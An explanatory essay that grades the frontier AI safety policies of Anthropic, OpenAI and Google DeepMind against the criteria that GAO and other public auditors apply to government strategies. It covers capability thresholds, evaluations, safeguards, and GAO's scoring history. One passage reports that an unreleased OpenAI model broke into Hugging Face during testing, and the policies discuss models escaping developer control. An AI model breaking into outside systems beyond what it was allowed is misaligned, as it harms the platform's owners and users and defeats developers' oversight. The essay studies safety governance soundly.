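# Grading AI Companies' Safety Policies by the Standards Auditors Apply to Government Strategies

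## What AI companies' safety policies are and who audits government strategies

An AI company's safety policy is a document that explains how the company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping a small group make a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks, or escaping its developers' control. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). These companies make the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models, respectively.

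Like AI companies in their safety policies, governments name dangers, set goals and promise action in their national strategies against terrorism or pandemics. Public auditors have long checked such strategies for omissions. The companies' policies are newer, and outsiders have less practice judging them.

### The parts of a safety policy

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. (The industry calls the most capable current models "frontier" models.) The policies differ a good deal in detail, but most have the same basic elements.

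A company begins by choosing its risk areas, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic says it includes automated research because, if models speed up AI development enough, all the other dangers could also develop very quickly. Within each area, a company works out threat models, which are plausible paths from a model's abilities to a catastrophe.

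A company derives capability thresholds from its threat models. These are described levels of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a review once a model reaches them. They are based on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet done harm with it, because a company can test for an ability before it releases a model, while evidence of actual harm arrives too late to be of much use.

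Staff then test their models against the thresholds, in what the industry calls evaluations. A careless test tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a model that performs poorly for a tester in a hurry may do far better for someone who gives it tools, time and well-chosen instructions. Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests must be conservative. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

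If a model reaches a threshold, the policies call for safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the restraints the company trained in. Eleven of the twelve policies cover these safeguards. All twelve cover safeguards on use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who keep making such requests.

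The last part of a policy is a decision to proceed or stop. METR counted nine companies that set conditions for halting a model's release and eight that set conditions for halting its development. This part does the most to distinguish a policy from a description of good practice, because the company states in advance what would make it hold back a product. The count dates from December 2025, and at least one of the policies has changed since then, as METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development or release only in certain scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

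### One threshold from start to finish

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company judges this using scenarios it has worked out beforehand. In other words, the test is whether a group without a state's money or laboratories could do much more damage with the model than without it.

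Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. Its testers run "early warning evaluations" built around the scenarios and try to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would probably add. Because a model can improve between full assessments, the company also sets an alert threshold somewhat below the real one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely, with outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan may call for safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the real threshold and the risk is acceptable, it may instead adjust the alert threshold.

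The company may go ahead with a model that reaches none of the thresholds. If a model reaches the weapons threshold, the security team should protect its weights to Security Level 2+, Google DeepMind's term for the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or private groups. Another team builds safeguards on the model's use, attacks them to see whether they hold, and estimates the remaining risk. It then writes a safety case, which is a checkable argument that the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable.

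"The appropriate governance function" inside Google reviews that argument, called a safety case, and Google releases the model to outside users only if the reviewers accept the case. They may consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds given the models already available. A release adds less danger if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. After release, Google watches for incidents and may revise the safety case. For this threshold, the review of safeguards on use applies only to outside release, so Google's own staff can keep developing and using the model without it.

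This sequence ends with a judgment about whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", but Google DeepMind attaches no number to that word. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An auditor would ask what the reviewers compare the remaining risk with.

The other two companies describe the same danger in different terms. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted by METR, concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will not release a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic's threshold concerns help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in creating weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as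 its existing ASL-3 package, which includes automated filters, controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing another's, partly because the three companies use different baselines and consider different attackers.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first safety policy on September 19, 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its own policy on December 18 and called it a living document. Google DeepMind published its first version on May 17, 2024.

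That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies. Four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, fewer than the number of signatories. Besides the three already described, they came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Cohere and NVIDIA give more weight than the first three companies do to risks in particular fields of use, including unlawful discrimination, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores. Some laws now require such policies. California's SB 53, for example, obliges large frontier developers to write, follow and publish one.

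### The three policies as they stand in December 2026

| Company | First version | Latest version | Risk areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
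| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

"Misaligned" and "misalignment" in the table refer to a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic revises its policy most often. Its public list of versions reaches nine with the July edition, five of them from 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The current structure dates from a complete rewrite in February 2026 and centres on a table of four thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It declines to commit to the industry column on its own, arguing that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

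The rest of Anthropic's policy mostly requires the company to produce other documents. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. It must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. A section on governance covers the official responsible for the policy, the handling of staff complaints, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. Anyone who reads only the policy will miss much of the detail an auditor would look for, because that detail is in the roadmap and the Risk Reports.

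OpenAI's framework, the oldest of the three texts, has two threshold levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a kind of severe threat with no ready precedent, so it also needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models behind both levels.

The Preparedness Framework has not changed since April 2025, but on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document has chapters on incident response, security, outside experts and the allocation of responsibility for managing risk. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the Preparedness Framework's three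 categories. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the new document as an application of relevant parts of it. This complicates grading, because a subject missing from the first document may appear in the second.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its growing concern to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that a coming model named Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, and it planned to involve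 outside organisations in the revision. It was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later, when *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reported that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical level. Version 2 is still the latest published text, so any judgement of the framework applies to a document that OpenAI has called out of date.

Google DeepMind's framework mostly describes procedure. It opens with a five-step process, from identifying risks to deciding whether to accept them, then applies that process to misuse and to the dangers of automated AI research and misalignment. The April 2026 revision added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, raised the recommended security for several existing thresholds, and included a one-paragraph description of the company's internal governance for the first time. The company promises to review the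 framework at least once a year.

### Audit institutions and what they look for

An audit institution is a public body, independent of the government it examines, that reports on how public money and programs are managed. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term, which is longer than any president can serve. Britain's National Audit Office reports to Parliament, and the European Court of Auditors examines the spending of the European Union. These bodies publish their findings, recommend improvements and later check what has happened, but they generally cannot order a ministry to change.

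Much of government auditors' work is financial audit, which establishes whether an organisation's accounts fairly represent its finances. A performance audit examines whether a program is well run and achieves its purpose. Suppose a health ministry buys a stockpile of vaccines. The financial auditor checks that the ministry recorded the purchase correctly and that the doses exist. The performance auditor checks whether the doses would reach hospitals in time, who would order their release, and whether anyone has rehearsed the process. A ministry with accurate accounts can still fail on these points.

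Performance auditors compare what they find against a stated standard, called an audit criterion, rather than relying on their own opinion of good management. A criterion may come from a law, the organisation's own targets or accepted good practice. For example, an auditor might hold that a strategy should name who must act and by when. If a cybersecurity strategy promises to "strengthen" government networks without naming an agency or a date, the auditor reports the gap and explains what may go wrong because of it. Because the criterion is stated, both sides know what they are arguing about if the ministry disputes the auditor's reading or the standard itself. A second auditor with the same text should also reach roughly the same result.

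GAO has had a standard for national strategies since 2004, a list of six desirable characteristics. It applies them to the written strategy, so a good result doesn't prove that the program works, and capable officials may do good work under a poor document. Gaps in the document still matter, because if an agency sets no deadline, nobody can hold it to one.

Unlike federal departments, AI companies spend their investors' money, and GAO has no general right to inspect their files. But their policies concern dangers to the public, and the public has to judge those policies mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Would these three documents meet auditors' standards if a government had published them as its strategies for catastrophic risk from AI?

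## The criteria auditors use and how government strategies score

GAO wrote its own standard for national strategies because it could find no existing one to use. In the two years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published seven strategies that dealt wholly or partly with terrorism. A House subcommittee then asked GAO what an effective national strategy should contain and whether these seven contained it. Yim (2004), a GAO managing director, answered in the testimony *Combating Terrorism*.

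### How GAO built the list

Statutes prescribed some of the content of two of the seven strategies, on national security and on money laundering, and GAO staff first considered whether those requirements could apply to national strategies in general. They also studied the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA), which makes federal agencies plan their work and report on results, along with White House management guidance, the literature on strategic planning and GAO's own earlier reports. GAO collected recommendations from three commissions on terrorism and national security that Congress had chartered, and commentary from research organisations such as RAND and Brookings. It consulted its economists so that the criteria would cover costs and benefits.

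GAO staff kept the items from this material that were supported by legislation or executive guidance and often cited by other sources. They grouped these into six characteristics, ordered from a strategy's conception to its implementation. GAO acknowledged using its judgment and called the list a first effort that might evolve.

Legal support was stronger for some characteristics than for others. For resources, GAO cited the money laundering statute, which required three-year projections of programs and budget priorities. For problem definition and risk assessment, GAO found no law that required any of the seven strategies to include them. It relied instead on related texts, such as the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which required the new Department of Homeland Security to assess vulnerabilities.

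This procedure shows that many informed people thought these features belonged in a strategy, but GAO did not test whether strategies with them work better. Some practical evidence suggests that leaving them out causes trouble. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the department's plan for 5G mobile networks and found that work had started on all 17 of the plan's components. But the inspector general could not fully assess progress because the plan lacked key elements such as timelines and milestones.

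### The six characteristics and their elements

GAO breaks each characteristic down into elements, the specific items a reviewer looks for. The 2004 list has 38 of them.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Elements in the 2004 list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Why the strategy exists, what it covers and how its authors produced it | Purpose; comparison with other national strategies; functions or activities covered; guiding principles; the law or event that prompted it; the drafting process; definitions of key terms |
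| Problem definition and risk assessment | The problems and threats the strategy is aimed at | Problems, their causes and setting; an assessment of threats and vulnerabilities; the quality of the data, including unknowns |
| Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures | What the strategy should achieve, by what steps, and how anyone will know | Desired end-state; hierarchy of goals and objectives; specific activities; priorities, milestones and outcome-related measures; specific performance measures; a process for monitoring and reporting; limits of the indicators |
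| Resources, investments and risk management | What the strategy will cost, who pays and where the money should go | Resources involved; their types, such as money, staff and technology; their sources; economic principles; ways of allocating resources; mandates or incentives for others; fiscal discipline; links to budgets; risk management principles |
| Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who will carry the strategy out and how they will work together | Roles of specific federal offices; roles of states, localities, companies and foreign partners; who leads and who supports; a framework for accountability and oversight; changes to the organisation; coordination processes; how to resolve conflicts |
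| Integration and implementation | How the strategy fits with other strategies and with the plans beneath it | Links to other national strategies; links to implementing bodies' documents; details of specific strategies and plans; implementation guidance; details of subordinate plans, such as staffing |

Risk appears in two of the characteristics because GAO treats it as a two-part process. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong, how exposed the likely targets are and how much they matter. Risk management uses that information to decide where to spend. For instance, a port authority might assess which of its terminals an attacker could reach most easily, then decide which one gets the new scanners. A strategy can include a good risk assessment but no risk management.

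Under the third characteristic, a strategy should include outcome measures, which are harder to produce than output measures. An output measure counts work done, such as the number of inspectors an agency has trained. An outcome measure shows whether the intended result came about, such as a fall in the number of weapons that get past the inspectors.

GAO makes some allowance for secrecy and for immature fields. If the details of a risk analysis are classified, a public strategy can still describe the analysis in broad terms. If good performance measures don't exist yet, the strategy can set out how the government will obtain better data. In both cases, GAO still counts it against a strategy if it doesn't address the subject at all.

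The printed list has become shorter over time. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of the National Cybersecurity Strategy, lists only 20 elements and omits the accountability framework, the resolution of conflicts and the process for monitoring progress, among others. GAO describes the entries in both lists as examples, so neither list defines exactly what a strategy must contain, and an unlisted element can still count. For example, the draft of the 2024 review criticised the government for not documenting how agencies would resolve conflicts, although the table no longer included that item.

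### The scoring rule

Each characteristic gets one of three verdicts under the rule Yim set out. A strategy addresses a characteristic when it explicitly cites all the elements, "even if it lacks specificity and details". It partially addresses the characteristic when it explicitly cites only some of them. It does not address the characteristic when it cites none, or when its references are too vague or general to count.

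This rule is lenient, mainly because a strategy gets credit for mentioning an element, whether or not it addresses it well. A strategy that names federal, state and private money as its funding sources, without giving any amounts, gets the same credit as one that lists each contribution to the dollar.

The middle verdict, partial, is also very broad. GAO acknowledged that it covers strategies that cite most of the elements and strategies that cite few. The characteristic on roles has seven elements, so a strategy that cites one and a strategy that cites six are both rated partial. Readers learn little from the verdict unless they also know which elements are missing.

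In practice, GAO graded more generously than its own rule allowed. The National Strategy for Homeland Security got full credit for roles and responsibilities, yet GAO reported in the same testimony that none of the seven strategies defined an overarching framework for accountability or oversight, which is one of the listed elements. The National Strategy for Combating Terrorism got full credit for problem definition and risk assessment, but it was not among the three strategies GAO named as stressing the importance of assessing vulnerabilities. GAO also found that the strategies generally did not discuss the limits of their data. A full mark in 2004 therefore meant that a strategy covered the subject broadly, though it could still lack some elements.

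Members of GAO's project team reviewed one another's work at every stage, and other GAO teams that already knew the strategies verified the summary. These checks help different readers reach the same verdict, but they can't settle how much detail a strategy should have. GAO found no consensus on that among its sources and experts, and considered it unrealistic to expect every national strategy to give details on every characteristic.

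### How the seven strategies scored in 2004

| Strategy | Purpose | Problem and risk | Goals and measures | Resources | Roles | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security | None | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Homeland Security | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Combating Terrorism | Partial | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction | None | None | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
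| Physical Infrastructure | Full | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Secure Cyberspace | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Money Laundering | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Seven strategies were each graded on six characteristics, for a total of 42 verdicts. The strategies got full credit in 7, partial credit in 26 and no credit in 9. Four of the seven verdicts of full credit were for problem definition and risk assessment. No strategy got full credit for goals and measures, for resources or for implementation.

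All seven strategies got partial credit for goals. Each had high-level goals, objectives beneath them and activities to carry them out. The Homeland Security strategy, for example, had three goals and six objectives, with between 5 and 12 activities under each objective. But the strategies generally lacked priorities, milestones and performance measures. Only the Homeland Security strategy prioritized any activities, singling out four in the 2003 budget. The Money Laundering strategy named more priorities than the government could achieve in a reasonable time and did not rank them. It did set a few deadlines, such as April 2003 for a study of how terrorists might raise money over the internet.

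None of the seven strategies included an estimate of its cost, either in total or for any one goal. Three did not explicitly address resource needs or risk management. The Homeland Security strategy addressed costs most fully, with a chapter on them and a principle for balancing them against reductions in risk, but even it gave few details about the amounts.

Some strategies lost credit for roles because their wording was vague. The National Security and Combating Terrorism strategies often assigned a task to "the United States" without specifying which agency should do it. On implementation, several strategies relied on documents that others had yet to write. The Physical Infrastructure strategy, for instance, said that the Department of Homeland Security and other lead agencies would prepare detailed plans.

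The National Security strategy scored worst, receiving five of the nine verdicts of "none." GAO thought it appropriate for this strategy to contain fewer specifics because it sits above the others in the hierarchy. The Weapons of Mass Destruction strategy received three more. Its classified version contained more detail about responsibilities, which GAO could not discuss in public.

### Later reviews: 5G, cybersecurity and quantum computing

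GAO has since applied the six characteristics to strategies for newer technologies. The table gives its verdicts on four of these strategies, with the year of the review in each heading.

| Characteristic | 5G (2020) | 2018 cyber strategy and plan (2020) | 2023 cyber strategy and plan (2024) | Quantum computing (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Partial | Full | Full | Full |
| Problem and risk | Partial | Not full | Full | Full |
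| Goals and measures | Partial | Not full | Partial | Partial |
| Resources | None | Not full | Partial | Partial |
| Roles | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |
| Implementation | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |

Congress required the 5G strategy by law, and the White House issued it in March 2020. GAO's *National Security* (2020) found that the strategy described the problem and broadly identified vulnerabilities but contained no risk assessment and no discussion of costs. Officials said they had deliberately kept the strategy at a high level and would provide the details in a separate implementation plan. That plan was legally due on September 23 but was still unfinished when GAO published its review on October 7, and officials could not say whether it would cover every element. GAO gave the strategy no credit for the promised plan. Its recommendation that the plan cover all the elements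 was still open in November 2025.

A government strategy can score higher when auditors grade it together with its implementation plan. When GAO graded the March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy by itself, it gave full credit for three characteristics and partial credit for goals, resources and roles. Four months later the White House published an implementation plan with 69 initiatives. For each one, the plan named a responsible agency, any contributing agencies and the quarter in which the work was due. GAO then graded the two documents together and raised roles to full credit.

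That verdict also depended on information from outside the two documents. In its draft, GAO had still found a gap in coordination, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office in charge of the strategy, objected. Its staff described monthly meetings with the lead official from each agency, a route for taking disagreements to senior officials, and a contact list for every initiative. GAO accepted this and withdrew the finding. GAO now gives full credit if "available evidence" demonstrates every aspect of a characteristic, whereas in 2004 the strategy itself had to cite every element. An agency that shows auditors its internal records can therefore score higher than its published strategy would on its own.

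GAO was also fairly generous about risk assessment. It gave the cybersecurity documents full credit partly because they identified where agencies would need to assess risks in future, for example by having regulators analyse the cyber risks in their own industries. The 5G strategy lost credit because it had no risk assessment.

On goals, the cybersecurity plan had deadlines and deliverables but no outcome measures. The office said that it would use the share of initiatives finished on time as an overall measure, and that meaningful outcome measures did not exist in the cybersecurity field. GAO replied that the office could track, for example, alerts issued to companies, operations against criminal networks, and the cost of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The office objected that these were output measures. That was a fair objection to the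 first two, which mostly count the government's own work, but the cost of ransomware is closer to an outcome. The Treasury already collected the figures, about $886 million for 2021, and a fall would suggest that the policy was working, although it could also mean that fewer victims were reporting. The office agreed to GAO's recommendation on measures and, as of August 2025, expected to meet it in the plan's next update.

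GAO and the office never agreed about cost estimates. The office said that estimating the cost of the whole strategy was unrealistic because agencies often pay for such work out of their ordinary budgets. It added that White House rules stopped agencies from disclosing future budget plans. GAO accepted that some initiatives needed no separate estimate, but maintained that expensive ones, such as hiring more attorneys for cybercrime cases, did need one. In August 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as open and the office still opposed it.

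The strategy in that dispute is no longer the latest, because the Trump administration published a new National Cyber Strategy in March 2026. *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts five pages of content in the new strategy and finds that they raise considerable questions about how the government will put its ambitions into practice.

Quantum computing is the closest of these subjects to AI because it is still developing and could be dangerous. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects bank transfers and military messages. Federal agencies spend about $200 million a year on the field. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined a main strategy from 2018, a 2020 report on public comments, and five annual budget reports. When the main strategy did not fully address a characteristic, the reviewers checked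 whether the other documents filled the gap, alone or in combination. Two analysts did the grading, a third challenged their evidence, and all three had to agree.

The main strategy got full credit for its purpose and its definition of the problem. It set six policy goals, explained how they were developed, and discussed the threat to sensitive data. Even taken together, the documents only partly addressed the other four characteristics. They set goals but no objectives beneath them for quantum computing, and no performance measures. They reported current budgets but did not estimate longer-term costs. They listed the agencies involved but did not specify each one's role. The 2018 strategy had promised plans from each agency and an overall plan to combine them, but an official said in August 2025 that these were still not complete.

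Officials at the White House science office argued that national objectives for quantum computing were impractical because the technology was so new. But the Department of Energy had already set dated targets, including 1,000 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with low error rates within five years and 10,000 within ten. That suggests a young field can have interim targets. GAO was concerned that one agency's roadmap doesn't show that the other agencies share its aims. The officials also said that regular meetings kept everyone clear about their roles, but they could not produce a record of what was decided, and GAO did not accept the meetings as a substitute for written roles.

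None of the eleven strategies, these four and the seven from 2004, got full credit for goals and measures or for resources. These gaps have persisted across several administrations, so they probably have more to do with how governments write strategies than with any one team of authors. Describing a threat is safer for authors than setting a precise target or publishing a cost, which critics can hold them to.

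### What the law requires and what is only desirable

GAO calls the six characteristics "desirable", and no general law requires a national strategy to have them. When GAO reports that one is missing, it is usually pointing out weak practice, and the government can disagree, as the cyber office did about costs.

According to Yim, GPRA requires each agency to produce a strategic plan with a mission statement, goals and objectives, and to identify outside factors that could significantly affect whether it meets them. Agencies must also write annual performance plans and reports. These rules do not cover a national strategy that spans many agencies, although GAO thinks such a strategy should explain how it relates to the agencies' own plans.

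Congress can also prescribe what a particular strategy must contain. The money laundering statute listed twelve areas for the strategy to address, and called for budget priorities and evaluations of whether the policies worked. The statute on the National Security strategy required it to describe the country's goals and assess whether the country had the capabilities to carry the strategy out. These were the only two of the seven strategies in 2004 with contents set by statute, and neither got full credit on any of GAO's criteria. This suggests that a legal duty to cover a subject doesn't guarantee a thorough document, though it doesn't show that either strategy broke the law, because GAO wasn't testing compliance with the statutes.

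The quantum review is the clearest example of GAO using both legal and desirable standards. GAO compared the documents with the specific requirements in the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 and with its own list of desirable characteristics.

| Item | Standard | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year strategic plans, sent to the President and Congress | Required by the act | Undocumented meetings do not satisfy the requirement |
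| Annual report with the current budget and the next year's proposed budget | Required by the act | Partly met; the reports leave out the next year |
| Annual analysis of progress toward the goals | Required by the act | The reports describe activities but contain no performance measures |
| Assessment of the federal facilities and equipment needed | Required by the act | No broad assessment yet for quantum computing |
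| Objectives beneath the national goals for quantum computing | Desirable | Missing |
| A description of each agency's role | Desirable | Missing |

Where the act applies, GAO can say that officials have not satisfied a requirement. When an item is only desirable, GAO points to the consequences of leaving it out. It argues, for example, that without agreed objectives, companies and universities may not know how they could support national goals. A company's safety policy can now be judged in both ways, because some laws prescribe part of its content.

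### How other audit bodies choose their criteria

GAO's list is unusual because GAO designed it for judging the text of a strategy. Other audit bodies start from broader tests. The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, to which national audit offices belong, publishes standards for performance audits. Under these standards, auditors should choose criteria that suit the question, relate them to economy, efficiency or effectiveness, and discuss them with the body under audit. The standards do not specify what a strategy should contain. Consistent with the standard on discussing criteria, GAO staff discussed the six characteristics with the cyber office during their 2024 review.

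Britain's National Audit Office takes its main criteria from the National Audit Act 1983, which allows it to examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness with which departments use their resources. Economy is what the department pays for staff and supplies, efficiency is how much it gets out of them, and effectiveness is whether the spending achieves its aim. The act does not entitle the office to question the merits of the government's policy objectives. These criteria work best on a program that has spent money and produced results, so they are harder to apply to a document that mainly promises future action.

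The European Court of Auditors uses the same three principles, which EU law groups together as sound financial management. The EU's financial rules also say that objectives should be specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound, which comes close to GAO's third characteristic. In its 2024 special report on the EU's ambitions for artificial intelligence, the court applied this approach to the European Commission's plans for building up a European AI industry. The auditors found outdated investment targets and weak coordination between the Commission and the member states. The Commission had increased spending on AI research but had not monitored what that research contributed to the industry.

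## Adapting the criteria to a company's policy

Of these audit standards, GAO's list best suits a company's safety policy, but it still needs some changes. A company has no federal agencies and sends no budget to Congress, and it may publish dozens of safety documents without saying which make up its strategy. The procedure below adapts GAO's method to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An outsider applies the criteria, and GAO has no part in the verdicts.

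### Which documents count

GAO had to decide which documents to read when it reviewed the *National Strategy for Victory in Iraq*, which the White House's National Security Council published in November 2005. GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2006) graded the strategy alone and then together with seven other documents that State Department and Pentagon officials had named as part of it. Some of the seven were classified. They included a presidential directive, two campaign plans and the State Department's quarterly reports to Congress.

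The State Department still objected that GAO had misunderstood the published strategy, which was meant to give the public a broad overview and leave the details to other documents. GAO could answer this objection only because it had read those seven documents too. It replied that even taken together, the documents did not estimate future costs or make clear who would carry out key parts of the plan.

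GAO also criticised the government for spreading its strategy across many documents. Different agencies had written them at different times, so their contents were not directly comparable. GAO recommended covering all six characteristics in a single document.

A grader outside a company can't ask its officials which documents matter, but can check the policy. A supporting document counts if the policy requires the company to produce it or refers the reader to it for part of the policy's content. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports count because its policy requires both, and Anthropic states that its table of planned safeguards is only an overview of commitments set out more fully elsewhere. OpenAI's framework calls for reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and Google DeepMind's calls for safety cases. Those count to the extent that the companies have published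 them.

Documents written to satisfy a law are a harder case. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic states that it will handle legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents. OpenAI published its legal document a year after the Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on the later document. The fairest course is to treat both companies the same way: if the legal document contains an element that the company's policy lacks, the grader reports it beside the verdict without changing the verdict. This is somewhat strict on OpenAI, because its legal document goes beyond the Preparedness Framework on some subjects.

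Blog posts, interviews and reports on individual models do not count. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, reached a similar position after its 2024 scorecard, which covered everything a company had made public. For the next edition, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, read only the policies. They argued that a policy is a continuing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. They also thought that the wider approach favoured large companies, which publish more, and that reports on individual models varied too much in depth to compare fairly.

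This rule leaves out some real safety work. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing power. That is a large commitment, but OpenAI announced it outside the Preparedness Framework and could drop it without changing the framework, so the framework gets no credit for it. The monitoring does help show how the company behaves in practice.

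### The cut-off date

The cut-off is December 5, 2026, so the grades apply to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's promised rewrite gets no credit until the company publishes it, just as GAO gave the 5G strategy no credit for its promised plan.

### What each element means inside a company

Most of GAO's elements have a fairly obvious counterpart in a company. The table shows the ones that need some translation.

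| Element in GAO's list | What to look for in a company's policy |
|---|---|
| The law or event that prompted the strategy | The law, incident, test result or change in the industry that led to the current version |
| Threats and vulnerabilities | Threat models, capability thresholds and weaknesses in the company's own safeguards |
| Quality of the data, including unknowns | What the company's tests cannot measure or may get wrong |
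| Desired end-state | Risk tolerance, the highest level of risk the company will accept |
| Milestones and outcome-related measures | Dated safety goals, and measures of whether safeguards prevent harm |
| Resources and links to the federal budget | The company's own budget for safety, including money, staff and computing power |
| Roles of specific federal offices | The team or officer responsible for each task |
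| A framework for accountability and oversight | The board, trustees or outside reviewers who check decisions |
| How to resolve conflicts | Who decides when safety staff and product staff disagree |
| Links to other national strategies | How the policy relates to the company's legal documents and to other developers' policies |
| Links to implementing bodies' documents | Roadmaps, test plans and reports that put the policy into practice |

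The end-state is the criterion that fits a company's policy least well. For Iraq, it was a peaceful, united and stable country, which a government can describe and work towards. A safety policy is meant to prevent an event, and a company can go years without that event through luck. The closest substitute is a stated risk tolerance, which readers can compare with the remaining risk.

A few elements do not apply to companies. For example, GAO looks for ways of allocating resources to other bodies, such as grants and loans, and a company running its own safety program has little use for those. The grader leaves such elements out so that they don't count against any company.

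### What text earns credit

GAO has used a lenient rule and a strict one. In 2004, it gave a strategy credit for citing an element even without details. In the Iraq review, it rated each of 27 elements separately and counted an element as addressed only if the strategy cited all of the element's parts with "sufficient specificity and detail".

The strict Iraq rule works better for companies. Their policies tend to touch on every subject, so the lenient 2004 rule would hide most of the differences between them. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework gives some decisions to "the appropriate governance function". A grader could count that phrase as assigning a role under the 2004 rule, but under the Iraq rule would give it partial credit at best and have to look elsewhere in the framework for the body it refers to.

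Each element is therefore addressed, partially addressed or missing. A characteristic is fully addressed if the policy and its supporting documents address every element that applies, and not addressed if every element is missing. Otherwise it is partially addressed, and the grader lists what is missing because that rating covers a wide range of cases.

Company policies need two further rules. The first is that optional wording can earn only partial credit. For example, Google DeepMind writes that it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" where appropriate, and it would keep its word even if it never contacted anyone. Anthropic writes that it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so a reader can check whether it did. Stelling and colleagues also score optional wording lower than a firm commitment.

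The other rule is that Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations can count as a description of what others should do, but not as the company's own plan.

Even with these rules, two careful readers may disagree. In the Iraq review, three GAO analysts each filled in a checklist separately and then met to reconcile their marks. Three more did the same, and the two panels settled the remaining differences together. A lone grader has no panel, which makes it more important to give the text behind each verdict so that readers can regrade it themselves.

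### One element graded in full

A small element of the first characteristic is a discussion of what led officials to write or update the strategy, such as a law, an order or an event. In a company's policy, the grader looks for an explanation of what led to the current version.

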